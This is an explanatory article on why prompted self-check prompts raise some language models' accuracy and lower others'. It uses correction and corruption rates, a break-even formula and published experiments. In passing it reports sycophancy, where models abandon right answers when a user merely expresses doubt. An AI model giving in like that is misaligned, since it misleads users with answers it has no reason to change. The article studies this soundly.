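# Why self-checking prompts help some AI models and harm others

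## What is a prompted self-check, and when does its effect reverse?

A self-check is a prompt that makes an AI language model examine an answer it has already given, without any outside information. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) told four models to find problems with their answers to a set of logic and physics questions, and then improve those answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 44.0% correct to 48.5%, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.7% to 79.0%.

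Self-checks are attractive because they take only one more message and need no human reviewer or second system. A prompt that reduced errors on one model is also easy to reuse on another. But if its effect reverses there, the prompt will add errors, and nobody will notice without measuring again.

### How models come to differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model in stages. Most developers publish only part of their training recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all of theirs in *Olmo 3*, along with the data and the intermediate versions of the model, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example.

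In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining takes most of the time. For the version with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has had little training in answering as an assistant.

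Supervised fine-tuning provides that practice. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses just as it learned to predict web pages.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers to copy. A person or another AI picks the better of two responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the judges' choices, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

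*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as replacing the learned reward model used in RLHF with a fixed rule. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, a program compares the result with the known answer or runs the tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers rely on this stage to build reasoning models, such as Olmo 3 Think, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

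The order of these stages varies between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before preference training and finished with a further alignment stage.

A model family, such as Qwen, Llama, Claude or GPT, is a set of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training recipe. Training can still differ within a family. The Olmo 3 developers turned a single base model into a reasoning version, a version for short direct replies, and a version that skips fine-tuning and goes straight to reinforcement learning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) separates the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had the full reinforcement learning, from smaller Qwen3 models that learned by imitating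 larger ones. So a finding about Qwen3 at one size may not hold at another, and a difference between two families could come from any of several training stages.

### Three kinds of self-check

The prompt in the opening example is a critique-and-revise check, in which the model reviews its answer and then writes a new one. The first message, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," comes from earlier work and recurs throughout the literature. A second message tells the model to improve the answer. Some experimenters combine the two messages.

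A prompted self-check can correct a wrong answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 calculates the cost of gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests. The host needs 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter of them will not come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracts the missing quarter twice and gets $18. When told to look for problems, it finds the double counting and corrects the total to $24. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the same prompt makes a correct answer wrong. Asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, a model correctly picks "field" from five options. After the prompt, it responds that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest".

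In a self-verdict, the model only judges whether its answer is correct. A typical prompt is "Is the answer above correct? Reply yes or no." The answer doesn't change, so there is no before-and-after accuracy to compare. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) therefore treats such checks as a classification problem, measured by how often the model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. A verdict can be useful even if the model can't fix its wrong answers, for instance in deciding which answers a person should review.

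The bare challenge expresses doubt without giving a reason. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model may then work through the question again, or it may just give in to the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

None of these prompts contains a fact about the question, but not all of them are neutral. "Find problems" presupposes that there are problems, and Liu and colleagues argue that this alone pushes models to abandon good answers. A bare challenge implies that the user knows better.

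Models also correct themselves without being prompted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' half-written reasoning and let them continue, and in 27% of cases the model fixed the error as it went. These corrections don't count as self-checks here because nobody asked for them. But they complicate matters for reasoning models, which may have checked an answer several times before anyone tells them to.

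### Checks that bring in something new

Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without external feedback from a person, another model or a tool. A programmer who runs the model's code and pastes back the error message supplies external feedback, and so does a search engine. An experimenter who knows the right answer and lets the model revise only when it was wrong also supplies external feedback, though less obviously.

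The distinction matters because external feedback shows whether an answer needs fixing, which is the hardest part to judge. But even external feedback doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a helper model that could see the true answers commented on other models' attempts over repeated rounds, yet those models' accuracy still levelled off below what they would have reached by taking in all of the comments.

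Some apparent reversals fall outside the definition of a self-check because the model does more than re-read its own answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that a verification step helped Qwen2.5-7B and harmed Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining several facts, but that step queried an information source again.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its own output, rewrites it and repeats the cycle. When the task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the method raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%.

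Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replied later that year with experiments on reasoning. They used GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After one round of critique and revision, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

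Huang and colleagues found that two of the earlier studies reporting gains from similar prompts had used the known answers to decide when to stop. Revision ended as soon as the model was right, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, compared with 38.1% without it. Although this is one model on one task, a gap that large is a good reason to distrust any self-correction result that does not specify when the model stops revising.

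Self-Refine had a different flaw. Its first prompt for the concept-writing task did not clearly say that the text had to include every concept. That requirement became clear only at the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues put it into the first prompt, concept coverage was 81.8% before any revision and fell to 75.1% after revision with Self-Refine's feedback.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found two faults in much of the literature. Some experiments used information that no real user would have. Others compared the revised answer with a first answer that the experimenters could easily have improved; in one case, the examples shown to the model for its first attempt had wrong labels. Apart from such studies, the survey found no major work in which a model's own prompted feedback improved its answers on general tasks.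 It allowed for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time.

The survey did not settle whether self-checking helps. Liu and colleagues reran the Huang prompts alongside neutrally worded ones, with random variation in the output switched off, and the neutral prompts gave small average gains for all four models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction improved the pooled results of five recent models on every benchmark tested. In a pilot study in *ReFlect* (2026), however, two models paused regularly to audit their own reasoning on long multi-stage problems, and this never beat the baselines. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that prompts to critique or verify slightly harmed the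 reasoning of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Much of this debate was about whether self-correction works at all, or on which tasks. Pooling results across models, as Stav and colleagues did for their main result, can hide a model that did worse with self-checking.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a case where the same self-check, on the same task and by the same measure, improves one model and worsens another. Each model's results must meet Reitich's conditions for a fair before-and-after comparison, which are the same questions both times and one rule for what counts as success. The wording of the self-check must also match across models. On the maths problems, Llama 2's score fell to 43.5% when Huang and colleagues told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when they told it to verify its answer and explain. The permitted length of the reply must match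 too, since Lee found that one model lost accuracy after a bare challenge when its replies had to be short and gained accuracy when they could be long.

Many striking contrasts between models are differences in the size of the effect, not its direction. Stav and colleagues tested satisfiability problems, in which a model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. With the self-check, Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Mistral Large gained about twice as much, but both models improved. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both did worse on CommonSenseQA after self-checking, but GPT-4 lost 2.5 points and GPT-3.5 lost nearly 38.

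A model that gains on one task and loses on another also shows a difference between tasks, not a reversal. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on the satisfiability problems. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, its average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.89, and Stav and colleagues noticed that it had replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. That drop is a candidate for a reversal only when compared with the results of the other four models on Codenames, all of which improved.

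A gain for one model and a loss for another is only a candidate reversal, because a small loss may be noise. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 3.75 points and Mistral Large lost 1.25, but Stav and colleagues report statistical significance only for gains. The loss in Lee's data may also be noise. On a set of science questions, the bare challenge raised Qwen3-4B's score by 3.9 points and lowered OLMo-2-7B's by 1.2, but the 95% interval for OLMo runs from a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 2.4. The two models can also come from the same developer. OpenTrain's summary of a 2026 experiment by Liu and Meng on repeated self-correction lists a gain of 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and a loss of 1.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

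The scores of Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo moved in opposite directions by more than four points each, a wider split than in most of these pairs. But this reversal depended on the prompt as well as the models. When Liu and colleagues gave both models the neutral wording on the same logic and physics questions, both scores rose by about a point, to 44.9% for Mistral and 84.8% for GPT-4 Turbo.

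## How can the same habit of revising help one model and harm another?

A self-check can change a model's score only by turning wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones. A model that starts out mostly right has more right answers to spoil than wrong answers to fix. So the same way of revising can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### The accounting identity

Suppose a model gets 300 out of 400 questions right, a baseline accuracy of 75%. After a self-check, it fixes 40% of its wrong answers (40) and spoils 5% of its right ones (15), so its score rises by 25 questions, or 6.25 percentage points. A stronger model with the same two rates gets 380 questions right at first, or 95%. It fixes 8 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 19 of its 380 right ones, so its score falls by 11 questions, or 2.75 points.

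To put this in general terms, let *p* be the baseline accuracy. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and let *k* be the corruption rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, so corrections add (1 − *p*)*c* to the score. Right answers make up *p* of the total, so corruptions take away *pk*. Therefore:

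change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pk*

This is arithmetic, not a theory of how models behave, so it holds exactly for any set of questions where someone has marked both the first and revised answers. An answer that changes from one mistake to another doesn't affect the score.

The break-even accuracy is the baseline accuracy at which gains and losses cancel. Setting (1 − *p*)*c* equal to *pk* and solving for *p* gives *c*/(*c* + *k*). With a correction rate *c* of 40% and a corruption rate *k* of 5%, the break-even accuracy is 0.40/0.45, or 88.9%. Such a model gains if it starts below 88.9% and loses if it starts above. The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it is the same for a model that fixes 4% of its errors and spoils 0.5% of its right answers, although that model's score moves only a tenth as far from the same starting accuracy.

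Reitich's version of the same condition is that the correction rate must exceed the corruption rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the baseline accuracy. Liu and Meng reached the same boundary independently. The multiplier is 3 at a baseline of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

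Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, including two versions of Llama 3.1 that each fixed 35.0% of their errors. The 8-billion-parameter version started with 17.4% of its answers right on the GSM8K maths problems. It spoiled 19.1% of those right answers when revising, but its score still rose by 25.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter version started at 89.3% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. It spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, yet its score fell by 1.1 points.

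These two results don't show that revising helps one model and harms the other, because the tasks differ. The small model's baseline also looks too low. The older Llama 2 scored 62.0% on a sample of the same maths problems in Huang and colleagues' tests, so something in the set-up probably lowered the small model's first score, and part of the 25.5-point gain may just be recovery from that.

### What total scores leave out

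To measure the two rates, an experimenter has to record whether each answer was right before the self-check and whether it was right afterwards. Reitich calls this a paired audit. Many published experiments report only the total score before and after, and very different patterns of revision can produce the same totals.

Reitich's example is the GPT-4 result from Huang and colleagues, in which the score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must have spoiled 8 more answers than it fixed. It started with 9 wrong answers, so it could have fixed anywhere from 0 to 9 of them and spoiled from 8 to 17 right ones. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the corruption rate must be between 4.2% and 8.9% of the 191 answers that were originally right.

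So the fall in GPT-4's score is evidence that it abandoned right answers, but not that it couldn't correct wrong ones. In some runs, Huang and colleagues used the known answers to stop GPT-4 from revising once it was right. It couldn't spoil a right answer in those runs, and its score rose to 195, so Reitich could infer that it had made exactly four corrections.

### What happens over repeated rounds

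Some systems run a self-check several times. Accuracy after each round is the share of all answers that were right and stayed right plus the share that were wrong and got fixed, or *p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *k* and *c* stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is the break-even accuracy.

With the rates from the worked example, each round moves a model's accuracy 45% of the way to 88.9%. The model that starts at 75% rises to 81.3%, then 84.7%, then 86.6%, while the one that starts at 95% falls to 92.3%, then 90.7%, then 89.9%. Given enough rounds, both would score about 88.9%.

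Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, and accuracy converged on the same level each time. With an "Are you sure?" prompt on the maths problems, the limit was below the model's baseline, and accuracy fell towards it.

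Constant rates are still a strong assumption. In those experiments the model saw only its latest answer in each round, which kept the rounds alike. In an ordinary conversation it also sees its earlier attempts and reviews, and these may change what it does next.

The mix of errors also changes from round to round, because the model tends to fix the easy ones first. Imagine 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are careless slips that the model fixes 80% of the time and 50 are misunderstandings that it never fixes. In the first round it fixes 40 of the 100. That leaves 10 slips and 50 misunderstandings, so in the second round it fixes 8 of 60. The correction rate has dropped from 40% to 13%, although the model hasn't changed.

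In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a much larger shift when they told models to refine their answers to 1,000 hard problems over several turns and marked the answers against checklists. In its first revision, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost about 6% of the checklist items it had previously met, and in its second it lost about 43%. Its correction rate also rose, from about 3% to 14%, so the first-round rates would not have predicted the second-round ones.

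Accuracy can't change direction if the rates are constant and add up to less than 100%, but two other results show small reversals. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 88.0% and then back up to 90.0%. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved for two rounds of correction and slipped slightly in the third. Either reversal could be noise; GPT-4 Turbo's recovery, for example, amounts to four questions out of 200.

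### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into two separate abilities. It defines confidence as the share of right answers that a model keeps (1 − *k*) and critique as the share of wrong answers that it repairs (*c*). Both terms describe only outcomes, and a model could repair an answer by luck, without noticing what was wrong with it.

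Yang and colleagues measured how often eleven models kept right answers and repaired wrong ones on six tasks, using a self-check that asked the question again. Some models mostly left their answers alone. On the maths problems, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model kept 95.9% of its right answers but repaired only 5.6% of its wrong ones, while Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% and repaired 44.9%. Models in the same family tended to behave alike, with both sizes of Llama 3 revising their answers more often than both sizes of Qwen2.5. Yang and colleagues suspect the pretraining data explains this pattern, but later training stages could also be responsible.

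Next they tried to push Llama 3 8B in each direction by changing the prompt. One version began, "I think your answer is likely to be correct." Another included the question "Are you sure?" and an instruction to reconsider. The table below shows the results on the maths problems, where the baseline was 71.0%. The last column comes from putting their rates into the identity.

| Self-check | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
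|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 91.7% | 44.9% | +7.1 points |
| "Likely to be correct" | 93.5% | 32.9% | +4.9 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 77.7% | 47.9% | −1.9 points |

The reassuring prompt preserved a few more right answers but left many more errors uncorrected. The doubting prompt had a worse trade-off, raising the repair rate by 3 points but lowering the share of right answers kept by 14 points. The same trade-off appeared on the two other tasks used to compare the prompts, and also when the model was given worked examples of keeping or changing an answer instead of an instruction.

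One plausible reading is that the wording mainly changes how often the model revises, and does little to help it tell a right answer from a wrong one. Zhang's results fit that reading. Eleven models revised the same first answers to the BoolQ questions under five instructions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. The more forcefully an instruction pushed towards switching, the more the extra corruptions (right answers changed to wrong ones) outnumbered the extra corrections.

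Training can improve a model's ability both to keep right answers and to repair wrong ones, so the trade-off between them is not inevitable. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When every training example showed a right answer being kept, the model kept 99.1% of its right answers and repaired 1.0% of its wrong ones. When every example showed a wrong answer being replaced, it repaired 98.9% and kept 1.3%, because it had learned to switch its answer whatever the question. When trained on a mixture of both, it kept 83.7% and repaired 57.8%, and the self-check raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers gave lower figures than the mixture for both abilities, and the self-check raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

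### Reversals from baselines and reversals from rates

Some reversals can occur even when both models revise in the same way, while others require a difference in how they revise, and Yang and colleagues' measurements include both kinds. The break-even figures in the table below follow from their rates. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, GLM4-9B is a small open model, and Qwen-Max is a closed model from Alibaba, where two of the paper's authors work.

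| Task | Model | Baseline | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% | +2.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | GLM4-9B | 64.9% | 19.0% | 12.1% | 61% | −1.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 95% | +2.0 |
| MMLU | Qwen-Max | 83.8% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 94% | +1.2 |
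| MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 49.6% | 11.6% | 81% | −2.0 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained and GPT-4 Turbo lost, although both models break even at a starting accuracy of about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that level and GPT-4 Turbo started above it. If they swapped revision rates but kept their starting accuracies, GPT-3.5 Turbo would still gain (1.9 points) and GPT-4 Turbo would still lose (2.0 points). The difference in starting accuracy is therefore enough to explain why one gained and the other lost.

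The same could be true of Mistral 7B's gain and GPT-4 Turbo's loss when Liu and colleagues told them to find problems with their answers. If both models had a correction rate of 14.7% and a corruption rate of 8.5%, they would get exactly the scores in that experiment. Nobody knows whether they had those rates, because the rates can't be worked out from the total scores. Some shared pair of rates will fit whenever the weaker model gains, the stronger one loses, and the stronger one stays ahead, so total scores with that pattern can't show that two models revise differently.

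When the weaker model loses accuracy from revising and the stronger one gains, we can tell from overall accuracy alone that they fix errors or spoil right answers at different rates. GLM4-9B lost accuracy from a baseline of 64.9%, while Llama 3 70B gained from a baseline of 90.7%. If they had shared the same rates, GLM4-9B's loss would mean that 64.9% was above the break-even accuracy, so Llama 3 70B, with its higher baseline, would have lost accuracy too. It gained, so the rates must differ, provided that neither change is noise. The measured rates confirm that Llama 3 70B fixed a much larger share of its errors and spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers.

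Comparing models with nearly equal baselines is another way to rule out the baseline explanation. On MMLU, Qwen-Max and GPT-4 Turbo started half a point apart, but Qwen-Max improved after revising and GPT-4 Turbo got worse. GPT-4 Turbo fixed about half of its errors, while Qwen-Max fixed one in nine. However, GPT-4 Turbo also changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and it had many more right answers than errors. With samples of 500 questions, changes of one or two points in overall accuracy could easily be noise. The gap in corruption rates is much harder to dismiss, with about 49 spoiled answers for GPT-4 Turbo and three for Qwen-Max.

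Both rates depend on more than the model. GPT-4 Turbo's corruption rate was more than three times as high on MMLU as on the maths problems. Reitich therefore treats the rates as specific to a particular prompt, set of tasks and scoring rule, and found that predictions based on them can be wrong even when only the mix of easy and hard problems changes.

A model's initial accuracy can also affect its correction rate. A strong model gets the easy questions right the first time, so its remaining errors may be the hardest to fix. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) reports that GPT-4 corrected only 8.0% of its own 2,696 wrong solutions to a set of maths problems, but 37.5% of Llama 2 70B's, and suggests that GPT-4's errors came from harder questions. Because GPT-4 did the correcting both times, the difference must come from the errors or from how GPT-4 treats its own work.

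In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) proposes that this happens generally, with stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. A DeepSeek model with 94.0% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 66% accuracy) fixed 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku (about 70%) fixed 29.1%. But DeepSeek fixed five of only 30 errors, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' results. Li's evidence that the errors were deeper is also weak, because the models classified their own mistakes.

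If the idea is right, a strong model needs a higher correction rate to break even and also has harder errors to correct. A low correction rate in a strong model is therefore not enough to show that its training made it worse at revising. Comparing models with similar baselines, as on MMLU, reduces this problem. A difference in training may explain why GPT-4 Turbo abandoned right answers so much more often than Qwen-Max there. The opposite results of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on the maths problems don't require such an explanation.

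## Which models gained and which lost when asked to critique and revise?

No model family was reliably good or bad at self-checking in the recent comparisons. Stav and colleagues tested five models on seven measures and found gains in 31 of 35 combinations. Zhang tested 29 open models on three tasks and found losses in 39 of 82. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models on three datasets, and only three avoided a loss.

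These totals aren't comparable because the experiments used different tasks and prompts as well as different models. The individual answers show a clearer pattern, with some models abandoning right answers several times as often as others on the same questions.

### Five models on seven measures

Stav and colleagues gave the same prompts to Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. The Gemini Pro results combine two versions because Google withdrew one during the experiment. On the satisfiability problems and the word games, the researchers used a single message to have each model check its answer and then keep or change it. On BBEH and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they had each model write a critique, then use that critique to write a new answer.

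The table below shows how much each score changed. The first four rows are in percentage points, and each game's row uses that game's own scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Measure | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | +30.3* | +17.9* | +14.1* | +22.2* | +3.0* |
| BBEH, short answer | +8.6* | +3.2* | +11.7* | +5.2* | +1.4* |
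| BBEH, multiple choice | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8* | +5.8* | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +3.0 | +2.5 | +6.5* | +7.0* | +1.2 |
| Hangman (0 to 100) | +1.7 | +0.8 | +9.2* | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Wordle (0 to 1) | −0.015 | +0.058* | +0.021 | +0.187* | +0.014 |
| Codenames (words per game) | +0.037 | −0.101 | +0.080 | +0.091* | +0.178* |

Mistral's revision rate in Wordle was 0.0%, so revising can't have caused its small drop in that game. It solved almost no games in either condition, and the drop presumably reflects variation between runs.

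The two losses on the multiple-choice part of BBEH are also negligible. Out of 400 questions, Mistral fixed 34 answers and spoiled 39, while Haiku fixed 51 and spoiled 53, and chance could easily produce either result. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between DeepSeek's and Mistral's corruption rates. DeepSeek spoiled 13 of its 156 right answers (8%), and Mistral spoiled 39 of its 111 (35%). This difference accounts for DeepSeek's gain and Mistral's lack of one, since their correction rates were almost identical (11.5% and 11.8%) and Mistral's lower baseline should have made a gain easier.

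Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 2.5 points, from 22 right answers out of 200 to 27, but there was little sign that it could tell which of its answers were right. It kept only five of the original 22 and answered 22 other questions correctly. If it had ignored its first answers and started again with the same final accuracy, it would have kept about three of them by luck. Because 178 of its first answers were wrong, almost any reshuffling could gain more right answers than it could lose.

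Haiku scored lower at Codenames after revising. A clue in this game has to lead a partner to several target words, and the score is targets found minus wrong picks. Each model played both the clue-giver and the partner, but only the clue-giver revised. DeepSeek, by contrast, started close to Haiku's level at 0.950 and rose to 1.030.

A high revision rate does harm only if the new clues are worse than the old ones. Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved significantly. Stav and colleagues attribute Haiku's loss to its replacing almost every clue, but this also makes the loss close to a direct comparison of its second drafts with its first, and the second drafts were worse.

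Judging roughly from the other Codenames results, Haiku's loss of 0.101 is about the size at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Over 400 games, Flash Lite's gain of 0.091 was significant, while DeepSeek's gain of 0.080 was not. Haiku's loss is this experiment's best candidate for a case where critique and revision made a model worse, but it concerns one model at one game. Haiku gained significantly at Wordle, where it changed 30% of its guesses.

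### Some models revise far more often than others

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) measured how often models change their answers when told to review them. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning mode they switched off. They tested the models on 262 hard competition-style maths problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

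The two models were nearly level before any revision. In a related experiment with the same questions, GPT-4.1's first answers were right 75.9% of the time on the maths problems and 66.4% on GPQA, compared with 79.4% and 68.6% for Gemini. But when both were told to review their work, GPT-4.1 changed its answers about eight times as often as Gemini on the maths problems (10.2% vs 1.2%) and about four times as often on GPQA (21.7% vs 5.2%).

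Some of the maths revisions may have changed only the format of the answer, since the scoring program treated 12π and 37.7 as different answers. Format changes can't explain the gap on GPQA, where every answer is a single letter.

GPT-4.1's revisions on GPQA lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 64.5%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the drop to 66% of the revisions ending in a wrong answer. They also report that less than 2% of revisions across their experiments changed a right answer to a wrong one. Together, these claims don't explain the drop, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy.

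According to the published figures, GPT-4.1 answered the 198 questions three times and changed 126 of its 594 answers. Of those changes, 43 ended in the right answer, and each must have fixed an error because a question has only one right letter. Those corrections alone would have raised its score by about 7 points. Instead, it finished with 12 fewer right answers, so it must have lost about 55. Up to 12 of those losses could be replies that the scoring program couldn't read, which leaves at least 43 right answers that GPT-4.1 changed to wrong ones, or about a third of all its revisions.

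So this is another case of a model abandoning right answers, which contradicts Nilayam and colleagues' proposal that the model mainly notices errors and fails to repair them. This doesn't affect their measurements of how often each model revises.

It is less clear whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini form a reversal. Gemini made only 27 revisions on GPQA across three runs, and six of them ended in the right answer. Because it revised so rarely, self-checking could have raised its score by about one point at most, or lowered it by about three.

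Nilayam and colleagues also ran debates, in which three copies of a model see one another's answers and respond over five rounds. Gemini gained 5.4 points on GPQA in these debates, while GPT-4.1 stayed level. This contrast isn't evidence about self-checks, because each copy sees answers other than its own. Much of the gain in such debates may also come from majority voting, since two copies that agree on the right answer can outvote a third.

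Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the experiment, lost 10 points on the GSM8K maths problems when told to review its answers, and 89% of its revisions ended in a wrong answer. It had plenty of errors to fix, since it started with only 42% right in the debate experiment, but a model that can't solve a problem the first time may not solve it the second time either.

### A prompt that stops the damage

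In Liu and Meng's experiment, o3-mini gained accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points, OpenAI's o4-mini stayed level, and GPT-5 lost accuracy. The experiment used two maths sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Liu and Meng write in their abstract that "four others" also lost accuracy. That would make eight models, but the abstract reports seven, so one of its counts must be wrong.

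The paper reports that a corruption rate of 0.5% cleanly separates the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. But under the break-even formula, the limit varies with a model's baseline accuracy *p* and correction rate *c*. The highest corruption rate a model can have without losing accuracy is *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table below gives this limit for several combinations of *p* and *c*.

| Baseline accuracy | Limit if the model fixes 10% of errors | Limit if it fixes 20% | Limit if it fixes 40% |
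|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A 0.5% limit on turning right answers into wrong ones is about right for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes a tenth of its errors. Strong models on school maths are often in that position, which may be why the limit fitted Liu and Meng's results. It fails elsewhere. Mistral Large spoiled 6% of its right answers to the satisfiability problems and still gained 30 points, because it started at 35% and fixed half of its errors. A model that starts at 99% and spoils 0.5% of its right answers will lose accuracy unless it fixes almost half of its errors. Liu and Meng derived the same formula, so the 0.5% limit is best read as a description of their sample.

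In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points with the ordinary prompt. With a "verify-first" prompt, which puts checking ahead of rewriting, it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones and gained 0.2 points. The difference between the two prompts was highly significant.

At a 2% corruption rate, even a model that started with every answer right would lose only 2 points in a single round of revision. If the rate stays at 2%, a loss of 6.2 points takes at least four rounds. A self-check that looks almost harmless in a one-round test can therefore do noticeable damage in a system that repeats it.

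With the verify-first prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed no right answers to wrong ones, but its score rose by only 0.2 points, so it was correcting almost nothing. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent losses, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training. The prompt made little difference to models that already rarely changed right answers to wrong ones.

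GPT-4o-mini would be classed as harmed by self-checks under one prompt and unaffected by them under the other. Any list of which models gained and which lost has this weakness, because it ranks combinations of models and prompts.

### Do reasoning models do better?

The ability to reason at length before answering doesn't guarantee that a model can self-check without losing accuracy. All three models that avoided losses in Liu and Meng's experiment have this ability, but so does GPT-5, which lost accuracy. GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger than o3-mini, so it probably started with fewer errors to fix. If so, that difference alone could explain why o3-mini gained and GPT-5 lost.

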